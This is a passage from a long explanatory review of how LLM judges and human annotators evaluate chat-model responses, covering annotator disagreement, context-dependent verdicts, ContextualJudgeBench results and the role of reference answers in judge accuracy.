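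The majority label also depends on whom the developer hires. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each pair, and *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two groups. Even when the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other, the groups gave different labels on 23.6% of pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Both groups still ranked the six chat models in the same order, because most of the differences cancelled out.

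That supports using majority labels for small leaderboards. However, Jha estimates an 86% probability that changing the annotator group would alter the order of a ten-model leaderboard. This cancelling protects training less, because a reward model learns from individual labels. Three LLM judges also agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, so a judge's measured agreement with humans depends partly on which humans it is compared with.

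### How much of the disagreement is error

The case for preserving disagreement is weaker if much of it comes from carelessness. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that developers should fix disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, and keep disagreement caused by annotators' beliefs and experience.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) overstates the findings of Zhang and colleagues when it cites them as evidence that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of disagreements. Zhang and colleagues' "errors" category covers mistakes in the chatbots' responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. They also inferred the causes of disagreement from the response pairs, without asking the annotators. The text doesn't show whether an annotator clicked carelessly, so if one response happens to be longer, a reader can easily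 attribute the disagreement to length.

A more direct test is to ask the same people again. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators on a graduate course label 720 pairs of responses in two ways, by choosing between the responses and by scoring each one separately. The choice implied by a person's scores matched that person's direct choice only 60% of the time, barely more often than two different people's direct choices matched each other (59%).

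Many of these mismatches were mild, with a preference in one format and none in the other. When Dsouza and Kovatchev counted those as compatible, self-agreement rose to 88%. But the pairs that caused large disagreements were mostly different in the two formats. If disagreement came only from lasting differences in taste, the same pairs should have divided people both times, so some of it must come from error or from the way the task directs attention.

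Removing a few bad annotators probably won't solve this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistently people rated harm within a theme and found a continuous range, with no separate group of unreliable raters.

Errors and preferences leave different patterns, which researchers can use to tell them apart. Someone who prefers short answers will choose them again and can say why, while a mistake is less likely to recur or to come with a good reason. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), annotators explained their labels for sentence comparisons, then judged whether each explanation supported its label. GPT-4 was the best automatic method tested for spotting the errors, but it did worse than people. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) uses a statistical model that accounts for annotators' backgrounds to remove labels that look like noise while keeping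 differences that recur within a group. On synthetic data with known true answers, it recovered those answers better than traditional ways of combining labels. Both approaches require a record of who gave each label, which datasets with only majority labels lack.

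## Contextualized Evaluations: questions that leave out the context

About a fifth of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined involved underspecified tasks, where two annotators can disagree and both be right because they have different users in mind. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tried to settle such comparisons by supplying the missing context. They had language models invent a plausible user for each query, then measured how verdicts changed when the judge was told about that user.

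### How many queries leave something out

The researchers sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets, and most of the queries came from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o sorted the queries by type, and a query could have several types.

| Type of query | Example | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76% |
| Closed-ended | What is the capital of France? | 27% |
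| Subjective | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 19% |
| Incomplete | What is the best team in the league? | 18% |
| Ambiguous | What is a transformer? | 2% |

Malaviya and colleagues conclude that benchmarks contain many underspecified queries, but this depends on counting open-ended queries as underspecified. A request for a summary of mRNA research has many good answers, yet a judge can often tell a good summary from a poor one without knowing who wants it. Incomplete and ambiguous queries, which are closer to the tipping question, make up at most a fifth of the sample.

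In a second count, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each labeled whether context would help in answering a query. All three labeled it helpful for 1,881 queries, or 53%, which falls between the earlier figures. This criterion is easy to meet, since context can help without changing which response is better. The rest of the study uses only these 1,881 queries.

### Inventing a user

For each query, the three models each wrote up to ten follow-up questions with a set of possible answers. For a request to plan five days in Switzerland, one question is about the budget, with the possible answers "economy", "mid-range" and "luxury". The researchers picked one model's list at random and kept only the questions that all three models considered important, which left about nine per query. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question so that the answers consistently described a single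 user.

Some of the questions ask for facts about the user, such as age, location or expertise. Others ask what the user wants from the response, such as a certain length, format or tone. The invented context can therefore include criteria for judging the response, such as a preference for short kitten names, as well as facts about the user.

One of the paper's examples, "Is coffee good for you?", shows that context can reverse a verdict. Suppose response A describes antioxidants and alertness and says that a few cups a day suit most healthy adults. Response B warns that caffeine can raise blood pressure and recommends asking a doctor before drinking several cups. The follow-up question is "Do you have hypertension?"

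If the user answers yes, B is better, because A leaves out the risk that matters most to them. If the user answers no, A is better, because B spends most of its length on a problem they don't have. A judge that isn't given the user's answer has to guess it or choose on some other basis, such as style.

Malaviya and colleagues compared three settings:

- **No context:** the responding models and the judge see only the query, as in most benchmarks.
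- **Context for the judge only:** the models answer the bare query, and the judge learns that the user has hypertension.
- **Context for both:** the models can adapt their responses to the user, and the judge can check whether they did.

Contextualized Evaluations tested three pairs of chat models that ranked close together on Chatbot Arena. Five LLM judges compared each pair's responses, and neither competing model was among the judges. People also judged the responses to 100 queries for each pair in each setting, with three people per query.

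### Agreement between evaluators

No gold labels exist for these queries, so agreement here means the share of verdicts that match the evaluators' own majority verdict.

| Models compared | Evaluators | No context | Context for the judge only | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | LLM judges | 68.0% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| | People | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | LLM judges | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
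| | People | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | LLM judges | 73.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |
| | People | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Context raised agreement in every row. All six gains for LLM judges are statistically significant, but only one of the six gains for people is (Claude against Llama, with context for both).

Without context, people agreed about as often as they would have by guessing, and the LLM judges did only a little better. Three people flipping coins would score 75% on this measure, and five would score 69%, because the majority is whichever side comes up more often. The exact baseline depends on the treatment of ties. If one verdict in ten were a tie, the scores would be about 69% and 62%. Agreement this close to chance supports the view that many of these comparisons are ill-posed as benchmarks usually present them.

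It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the context itself, because the experiment changed the information and the grading method together. Without context, the LLM judge only had to choose the better response, but with context it had to check each follow-up answer and choose the response that satisfied more of them. People given the context also went through the requirements one by one before giving an overall verdict. A useful control would give the judge the same list of requirements without telling it to count how many each response satisfied.

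Higher agreement also doesn't mean that the judges found what a user needs. Judges that apply the same checklist will tend to agree whether or not the checklist is sensible. Suppose the coffee drinker has hypertension and wants a short answer in bullet points. Response A is short and bulleted, while response B is neither but covers blood pressure. Counting the criteria each response meets puts A ahead by two to one, although B has the information that could affect the user's health.

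### Winners and stated reasons

Context also changed which model won more often. Each cell below gives the first model's win percentage, then the second's; the rest are ties.

| Models compared | Evaluators | No context | Context for the judge only | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | LLM judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | LLM judges | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
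| | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | LLM judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |
| | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |

When only the LLM judges had context, they reversed their ranking of two pairs and broke a near-tie in the third. The responding models had seen no context in either setting, so the shift came from the judging. When both had context, the responses changed too, so those results are less informative about judges. Claude's 75% may mostly reflect how well it adapts to a described user.

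People kept the same favourite in all three pairs when only the judge had context. As a result, the LLM judges and the people preferred different models in two of the three pairs, even though agreement rose within each group. The human figures come from fewer than 100 queries per setting, so differences of ten points could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign in them that context brought the LLM judges closer to people.

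With context, LLM judges called fewer ties, while people called more in five of six comparisons. The LLM judges' majority verdict was a tie on 6% to 8% of queries without context and on less than 1% with it. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people see no clear winner when both responses meet the user's needs well, while LLM judges check each requirement and magnify small differences. With about nine requirements to check, one response will often meet more of them than the other. This is the forced-choice problem again, even though the judges could call a tie.

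The researchers also asked evaluators to explain their verdicts and used GPT-4o to sort the explanations into surface reasons, such as style, tone, formatting and length, and content reasons, such as relevance, correctness and completeness. With context, the share of surface reasons fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

That change is modest, and the prompt probably produced some of it, because LLM judges given context were asked to mention which parts of it the winner had handled better, and "context adherence" counted as a content reason. The judges' stated reasons may also not be their real ones, as GPT-4o's opposite verdicts on Japanese business etiquette suggest.

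### Whom the default responses suit

A chat model's response to a query without context still depends on assumptions about the user. To identify these assumptions in GPT-4o, Malaviya and colleagues collected its responses to up to 1,000 queries for each of 12 attributes, such as age group or income. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated each response from one to five for its relevance to each kind of user. For income, it rated the same response separately for users at different income levels, such as low and high.

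GPT-4o's default responses suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than they suited experts. They also seemed to fit Western users, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. The paper compares this with the WEIRD samples of psychology research, whose subjects mostly come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.

The evidence for the social pattern is weaker, because it depends on one model, Gemini, to rate what other people find relevant. The researchers also had people rate 75 of the responses. Their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income. Contextualized Evaluations calls for stronger correlations before anyone relies on the result.

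If the pattern holds, missing context causes systematic error. A judge that makes the same assumption as the responding model, that the user is Western and well-off, will not penalize the response for it. Adding more judges that share the assumption would not correct the error. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) studies such defaults more directly, by putting the same questions to chatbots in English and Chinese and having human coders record which jurisdiction each answer assumes.

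Even when GPT-4o received the user's attribute in its prompt, its responses still fitted some users better than others. The gaps were largest for length, level of detail, gender and age group.

### Do the invented users resemble real ones?

Language models wrote the questions and possible answers and chose the final answers, so the resulting users may not correspond to any real users.

The researchers had 251 people check the contexts for 154 queries. Most reviewers considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important. They judged about 90% of the answer sets realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete.

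Plausible users are enough for some purposes, such as finding faults in a model's answers. A chat model that recommends several cups of coffee to someone who has just mentioned hypertension has made a mistake, even if such users are rare. But an overall win rate also depends on how common each kind of user is, which the reviewers did not assess.

Suppose response B, with the warning, wins 90% of comparisons for users with hypertension and 30% for everyone else. If a share *h* of users has hypertension, its overall win rate is

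0.9*h* + 0.3(1 − *h*) = 0.3 + 0.6*h*

B's win rate exceeds 50% only when *h* is above one third. If half of the users GPT-4o invented had hypertension, B would win 60% of the time, but if only one in five real users had it, B would win 42% of the time. The ranking would then be wrong for the people who use the model, even if every individual verdict were right.

The amount of context is also unusual, since few people give nine details about themselves before asking about coffee. The paper did not test how the results depend on the number of questions. A developer could instead take the context from real users' earlier conversations, with their permission, and invent users only for cases too rare to appear there.

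Even accurate context would not remove all disagreement, since two people with hypertension may still want different amounts of detail.

### When the judge has the context

A judge may fail to account for a user's medical history because it wasn't given the history or because it ignored it. More context helps only in the first case. To check whether a judge uses the history, researchers can show it the same pair of responses about coffee twice, once for a user with hypertension and once for a user without. If the judge uses the history, its verdict should reverse.

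Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, tested how well judges use the context they are given. Their benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, has 2,000 pairs of responses. Unlike in the coffee example, "context" here means only a text that the response must rely on, such as a document to summarise or the passages that a search system has found for a question. Answering from such passages is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

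The benchmark ranks its criteria so that every pair has a winner. The judge compares the two responses on each criterion in turn and stops at the first on which they differ:

1. **Refusal:** if the text contains the answer, a response that gives it beats one that declines. If the text doesn't contain the answer, declining is better.
2. **Faithfulness:** the better response makes only claims that the text supports.
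3. **Completeness:** if both are equally faithful, the one that covers more of the essential information wins.
4. **Conciseness:** if they are also equally complete, the one with less unnecessary material wins.

Suppose one response gives three facts from the text, and another gives six facts from the text and one made-up fact. The shorter response wins because faithfulness decides the comparison before completeness is considered. In one real pair, the question is who has the first pick in this year's NBA draft, and the text describes the 2015 draft. Both responses correctly name the Minnesota Timberwolves, but one loses because it adds that the Los Angeles Lakers would have the first pick in 2018, which the text doesn't support.

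Without a fixed order, such pairs could be ill-posed. Someone who wants a broad overview might accept one small error in exchange for three more facts, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the right criteria often depend on the developer's priorities. But the judge's instructions state the order, so a judge that prefers the longer response has failed to apply a rule it was given, whether or not faithfulness should always come first. With a similar order, the coffee checklist would not have given bullet points the same weight as blood pressure.

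The benchmark is divided into eight splits of about 250 pairs each. Two cover refusal, and the other three criteria each have one split for questions and one for summaries. Some pairs come from existing human ratings. For others, a language model wrote a bad response or altered a good one, for instance by leaving out some of its information.

### What the judges got wrong

Xu and colleagues tested 20 models and counted a verdict as correct only if the judge chose the right response in both presentation orders. Random guessing would score 25%, because each of the two choices has a 50% chance of being right. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, scored highest.

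| Split | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | SFRJudge 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, text has the answer | 96.0% | 92.0% | 87.6% | 64.0% |
| Refusal, text lacks the answer | 48.4% | 52.0% | 32.4% | 52.0% |
| Faithfulness, questions | 84.4% | 72.0% | 60.8% | 68.0% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2% | 50.4% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| Completeness, questions | 48.4% | 41.2% | 40.8% | 39.6% |
| Completeness, summaries | 63.7% | 60.6% | 53.4% | 56.2% |
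| Conciseness, questions | 15.3% | 20.4% | 44.7% | 12.9% |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0% | 26.2% | 36.1% | 22.5% |
| Average | 55.3% | 51.9% | 51.4% | 45.8% |

Salesforce trained SFRJudge specifically for judging. OpenAI's o3-mini came second overall with 52.6%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the newest ones would do.

On the two refusal splits, most judges correctly preferred an answer when the text contained one, but many also preferred an answer when it did not. Skywork-Critic 70B, another trained judge, scored 82.4% on the first split and 11.2% on the second. Position bias would have lowered both scores, so a preference for responses that say something definite is the likelier explanation. Zhang and colleagues' judge also preferred compliance to refusal, but people disagreed about the right choice in those cases, whereas here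 the text determines it.

On conciseness, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o scored below 25%, the level expected from guessing, on the question-answering pairs. In those pairs, the better response averaged 116 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the worse one averaged 281. Position bias could also push a score below 25%, but Xu and colleagues found that judges did well when the better response was longer and struggled when it was much shorter, which points to length bias. Some of the longer responses added quotations from the text, which a reader might welcome as evidence, so the judges may have given them more credit than the benchmark's rule allows.

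The judges did not always apply the right criterion when they chose the right response. The researchers had GPT-4o read the explanations that six judges gave for their correct verdicts. When they counted only the verdicts based on the intended criterion, accuracy was about 20 points lower on average. The judges usually had the right reason on refusal and faithfulness, but often not on completeness and conciseness. This gap is hard to dismiss, even though GPT-4o is an imperfect checker that averaged only 45.8% on the benchmark itself.

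To test whether four ranked criteria were too complicated for the judges, the researchers gave them only the criterion that decided each pair. This helped most with conciseness and with refusals when the text lacked the answer, the two areas where the judges had the strongest preferences. Overall the gains were small, because the judges still changed their verdicts when the order of the responses was swapped.

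Panels of three judges rarely beat their best member, and ten verdicts from the same judge were little better than one. Unlike Kohli's judges, who often made the same errors, these judges agreed only slightly more than chance. Even when judges disagree, a panel is accurate only if its members are right often enough to outvote the errors.

Judges were less accurate on long inputs. When the text was over about 1,000 tokens, six of the stronger judges averaged 64% accuracy with the shortest responses and 21% with the longest. The conciseness pairs from questions have unusually long responses and low scores, so they probably account for part of this drop. When the responses were short, a longer text reduced accuracy only slightly.

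*LongRM* (2025) reports a much sharper effect of context length. On its benchmark, most reward models did well with less than 1,000 tokens of context, but every model tested fell below 50% accuracy at about 4,000 tokens. No model was consistently above 50% between that length and 128,000 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as 70-billion-parameter models, so a larger judge was not a reliable fix.

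### Training judges to use context

Judges may misuse context because their training rarely required it. If so, training them on examples that do require it should help. Coman (2025) reports in *RAGferee* that reward models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, trained on only 4,000 context-based examples, beat general reward models with 70 billion or more parameters by 15.5 points on ContextualJudgeBench. The larger models were trained on up to 2.4 million examples of other kinds.

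Franzone, Noël and colleagues tried the same approach in law in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026). They first tested 14 open models of up to 27 billion parameters on part of ContextualJudgeBench, and most were barely better than guessing. They ran each comparison once, so guessing scores 50% and their results are not comparable with o1's 55.3%.

Most of these models favoured shorter responses, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found. The scoring method probably explains why. Franzone and colleagues did not ask the models for a verdict. They measured how probable each model found each response, by adding up the logarithms of its token probabilities:

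score = log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₜ

A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and each extra token lowers the summed score or leaves it unchanged. If the average logarithm is −0.5, a response of 60 tokens scores −30 and one of 120 tokens scores −60. A model might therefore favour short responses when researchers use this score, even if it favours long ones when it writes a verdict.

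For their own benchmark, the team used the average logarithm instead. The benchmark started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. In some cases, the model received the passage with the answer and nine irrelevant ones. In others, all ten passages were irrelevant, and the better response was to say that the evidence was insufficient. The ordered criteria resemble those of Xu and colleagues, but legal correctness replaces conciseness and comes before completeness. A response can be faithful to the passages and still reach the wrong legal conclusion.

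Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, scored 59.3% before training. Training on the original legal pairs raised this to 61.9%, and training on general pairs from ContextualJudgeBench instead raised it to 67.6%. In the legal pairs, good refusals were often much shorter than bad answers, so length could reveal the label. After the researchers rewrote responses to balance their lengths, training on the legal pairs raised the score to 81.8%, and adding the general pairs raised it to 84.9%. Some of this gain may come from the model learning the wording of the rewritten refusals. The labels came from a language model. Three other LLM judges largely supported them, but no legal expert checked them.

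In a separate test on American housing law, the statutes supplied as context had almost no effect on Ministral's answers before training. It chose "yes" almost every time, so it was right on all the questions whose answer was yes and on 0.3% of those whose answer was no. After training, it was right on 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions. It improved by only 4.3 points on bar exam questions, with wide margins of error. The skill of reading a supplied statute seems to carry over to new laws more easily than legal reasoning does.

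Other 2026 studies found that the effect of context varies with the data and the judge. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* gave safety judges extra information that explained a user's request. This information consistently improved their accuracy on one dataset but had no significant effect on another. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* studied systems of several AI agents. When judges could see the context an agent had received from its peers, some rated the same answer higher and others rated it lower. These changes show that the judges reacted to the context, but not whether they reacted correctly. To test that, a developer needs cases with known answers, like the coffee responses for users with and without hypertension.

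## No Free Labels: judges that do not know the answer

The verdict on the coffee responses depended on the user's medical history, but other verdicts depend on facts that are the same for every user, such as an accounting rule, and the judge may not know them. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had language models answer difficult questions and then judge responses to the same questions. This let them compare how well each model judged responses to questions it had answered correctly and to questions it had got wrong.

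### Questions with expert answers

Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance, each with a full worked answer. Each question took about an hour to write and check. In one, Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the question asks how the lease affects her accounts for 2023. The payments add up to $21,000, or $10,500 a year. She had the telephones for nine months of 2023, so her expense for that year is $7,875, although she had paid only $3,000 by then.

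Krumdick and colleagues added the 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-bench, which come with reference answers written by GPT-4. They corrected 15 of these answers, which either were wrong or reached the right final answer through invalid reasoning.

Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response as correct, incorrect or "not sure". The professionals who wrote the finance questions also graded the responses to them. The graders could see the reference answer and look things up, but they could not use a chatbot. If any part of a response was wrong, they marked the whole response incorrect. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

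Five of the six models also served as judges. The sixth, Gemma 2 2B, could not follow the required output format. In one task, the judge graded a single response as correct or incorrect. In the other, it chose between a correct and an incorrect response, and saw each pair in both orders. Each judge worked under three conditions: with no reference answer, with its own earlier answer as the reference, and with the human reference.

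### Questions the judge can and cannot answer

The table shows agreement with the experts on the pairwise task, measured by Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance level.

| Judge | Did it answer the question correctly? | No reference | Its own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
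| | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | No | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did worse on the questions it had answered incorrectly, and Phi 4 did no better than chance on them. Grading one response at a time was even harder, and without a reference, none of the five judges had a kappa above 0.18 on the questions it had answered incorrectly.

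An overall average would hide much of this. GPT-4o answered about 70% of the 200 questions correctly. If the two labels are equally common and the judge never ties, a kappa of 0.78 corresponds to 89% agreement and one of 0.30 to 65%. Combining them in a 70–30 mix gives

0.7 × 89% + 0.3 × 65% ≈ 82%

That is about as often as human experts agreed with one another on MT-bench, so a developer who saw only the average might trust the judge on every kind of question. The average also depends on the questions in the test. It would be about 87% if GPT-4o could answer 90% of them, and about 72% if it could answer 30%. A developer who validates a judge on easy questions will therefore overestimate its accuracy on hard ones, which are the questions that separate strong models.

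Most of GPT-4o's difficulty in judging the questions it had failed came from not having the correct answer, rather than from the questions being harder to judge. The human reference raised its kappa on these questions from 0.30 to 0.83, although the questions and responses stayed the same.

A second objection is that the human graders had the same reference answers. A judge that sees the reference might agree with the graders because it follows the same wording and conventions, not because it is better at recognising a correct response. To check this, Krumdick and colleagues took the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and gave the judges GPT-4o's answers as references instead. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.69 with the human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.46 with none. The human wording may account for some of the gain, but most of it came from having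 a correct answer.

### What the judge uses instead

A judge that does not know the answer can grade responses against its own wrong answer. Suppose a judge wrongly treats Abigail's expense as the amount she paid in 2023. It will consistently prefer a response that gives $3,000 over one that gives the correct $7,875. This is a bias because it favours every model that makes the same mistake.

The middle column of the table fits this account. A judge's own answer helped when it was correct, but when it was wrong it lowered kappa for four of the judges. Kappa did not change for Phi 4, as one would expect if Phi 4 had already been judging by its own wrong answers. The results for single responses are less consistent, since a judge's own wrong answer slightly lowered kappa for three judges and raised it for the other two.

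The same mechanism leads to self-preference, because a model that grades its own wrong response tends to repeat the mistake that produced it. On average, Krumdick and colleagues' judges accepted their own incorrect responses more often than those of other models. The difference was especially large when the judges had no reference or used their own answer as one. Human references reduced the difference but did not remove it. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports no significant self-preference when judges had reference answers. It also found that a model that had answered a question wrongly could still judge answers to it accurately once it had the reference.

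A judge with no answer in mind can only assess a response by how it reads. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The answering system retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. A judge that saw only this fluent, suitably cautious reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

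Kumar and colleagues relate this to a result from information theory called the data-processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct verdict, *X* what the judge is shown, *K* what it knows from training (its parametric knowledge) and *V* its verdict. The inequality is then

I(*Y*; *V*) ≤ I(*Y*; *X*, *K*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A verdict cannot contain more information about the truth than the judge had to begin with. If two responses about the last train from Leeds differ only in the time, and the judge has never seen the timetable, the right-hand side is zero. No amount of skill will then get the judge above 50% in the long run.

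These experiments do not measure how often judges rely on a mistaken answer and how often they rely on style. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because a rule against rewarding style might help a judge that has no answer of its own but would do nothing for one that mistakenly takes the expense to be $3,000.

### Generous verdicts

When judges grade one response at a time without a reference, they tend to err towards acceptance. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, first tested what each judge knew about the task and then compared its verdicts with and without a reference, in three languages. Without a reference, the judges tended to accept incorrect answers, and adding one changed up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings. On the subset that people had labelled, the changes generally agreed with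 human judgments.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found a similar pattern when 12 judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts. The scores bunched near the top of the scale, which the paper attributes to most responses looking strong when the judge has nothing to compare them with. Showing the judge two responses together can reduce this, but a judge that doesn't know the answer may still choose the wrong one.

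The effect on a benchmark depends on two error rates. Let *p* be the true share of correct answers, *a* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *r* the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge reports an accuracy of

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Suppose a judge accepts half of all wrong answers (*a* = 0.5) and rejects 5% of correct ones (*r* = 0.05). A system that is right 20% of the time gets a reported score of 59%, and one that is right 80% of the time gets 86%. The weak system gains 39 points and the strong one only 6, so the gap shrinks from 60 points to 27. The judge multiplies the true gap by 1 − *a* − *r*. The order of the systems stays the same if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. It can change if the judge accepts more wrong answers from one system than from another, as Krumdick and colleagues' judges did with their own answers.

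*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) reports a test in which six systems answered 755 questions about solar cells and were right 20.4% of the time. When given the reference answer, a judge based on Qwen3 14B accepted 10.3% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.6% of the correct ones. Although its error rate was higher on correct answers, there were about four times as many wrong answers, so it overestimated accuracy at 25.2%. Without the reference, neither this judge nor a smaller one with 8 billion parameters could tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

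Bad verdicts can also make responses worse when a system revises its work on the judge's advice. In a question-answering test by Kumar and colleagues, the judge saw the question and the answer but not the source material. After acting on its feedback, the system gave worse answers than it had at first. On an instruction-following test, the share of requirements the system met fell from 84% to 70% with feedback from a judge that saw only the output. Telling the system to revise its work without any feedback raised the share to 87%. The instruction-following test is harsher than normal use, since few developers would hide the whole task from the judge.

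### Can reasoning replace knowledge?

A judge can work out some answers that it hasn't memorised. Given two computer programs, it can trace each one on a few inputs and find the one that fails. Given the terms of Abigail's lease and the accounting rule, it can calculate the expense. But it can't work out facts such as the accounting rule itself or the time of a train.

In Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper, o3-mini scored 67.5 on JudgeBench's knowledge questions and 100 on its coding questions at the same effort setting. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before it answers, scored 50.6 on knowledge. More reasoning effort raised o3-mini's knowledge score by less than five points, so the 17-point gap between the models probably reflects more than time spent thinking. The comparison also slightly understates the benefit of reasoning, because o3-mini is a small model and small models usually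 retain fewer facts.

Newer models have replaced both and probably know more of the answers, but they still won't be able to answer some questions. Developers use judges to compare new models on questions that are hard for current ones, so test questions tend to get harder as judges improve. Some facts, such as tonight's timetable or the contents of a private document, will not be in any model's training data.

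Kumar and colleagues tested that last case with three 2026 judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. They used LLM-AggreFact, a set of claims that a source document either supports or does not. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The best judge scored 0.587 without the source document, while the worst scored 0.775 with it, so even the cheapest judge with the document was far more useful than the most expensive one without it. This is almost inevitable when the verdict depends on one particular document, so the result is weaker evidence about cases that depend on general knowledge, which a more expensive model might have.

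In a separate test, No Free Labels had two models answer questions instead of judging answers. Without supporting material, Llama 3.1 8B answered 31.6% correctly and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 44.6% correctly. With the material, they reached 92.6% and 94.8%, which narrowed the gap between them from 13 percentage points to 2.2.

### Supplying a reference answer

If the judge does not know the answer, a developer can put one in the prompt. In *No Free Labels*, the human reference raised agreement for every judge on both tasks, and Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference could outperform GPT-4o without one. GPT-4o's verified answers worked nearly as well as human ones, so Krumdick and colleagues suggest that people can check model-written references instead of writing them from scratch, which should take less time.

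Judges that are given a reference answer often make the opposite error and are too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) had an LLM judge compare GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with the official ones. The judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of the answers. It rejected 10.8% of all answers against the raters' judgment and accepted only 0.9% against it, so GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.1% according to the judge and 72.0% according to the raters. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the official one but less specific.

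A judge can be stricter with some styles of answer than with others, so its strictness may not lower all scores by a similar amount. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) used a judge with reference answers to measure how much a cue helped Llama 3.1 8B recall facts. The judge disagreed with the researchers' labels on 14 answers, and in 13 of those cases it had rejected a correct answer. It underestimated accuracy by 6.3 points without the cue and by 9.3 points with it, so the measured benefit of the cue was 20.1 points instead of an estimated 23.1. That estimate has a wide margin of error, from 11.8 to 29.9 points, so the effect of the strictness is uncertain.

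A reference can also mislead a judge when a task has many good answers. Kumar and colleagues found that a correct reference helped judges on questions with a single answer but harmed them on news summaries. When the judge saw a correct summary instead of the article, its balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it had with neither. Seeing the article raised the judge's precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error, but adding the summary erased 82% of that gain. This is probably because a good summary can include a fact that the reference summary leaves out, which the judge then treats as an error. Similarly, a judge given "Pebble" as the reference answer to the kitten question could mark "Smoke" as wrong.

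Krumdick and colleagues also tested wrong references by editing the human ones so that each kept its style but reached an incorrect answer. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.21 with these references and 0.46 with no reference. The judges mostly followed the false references and rejected correct responses. A reference from an unrelated question did not have this effect, probably because the mismatch was obvious. Faulty references also occur in real benchmarks, including 15 of the 40 in MT-bench.

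### When the reference contradicts the judge

Krumdick and colleagues noticed a few cases in which a judge detected the error in a false reference, overruled the reference and graded the response correctly. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied this behaviour on a larger scale and treated it as a failure.

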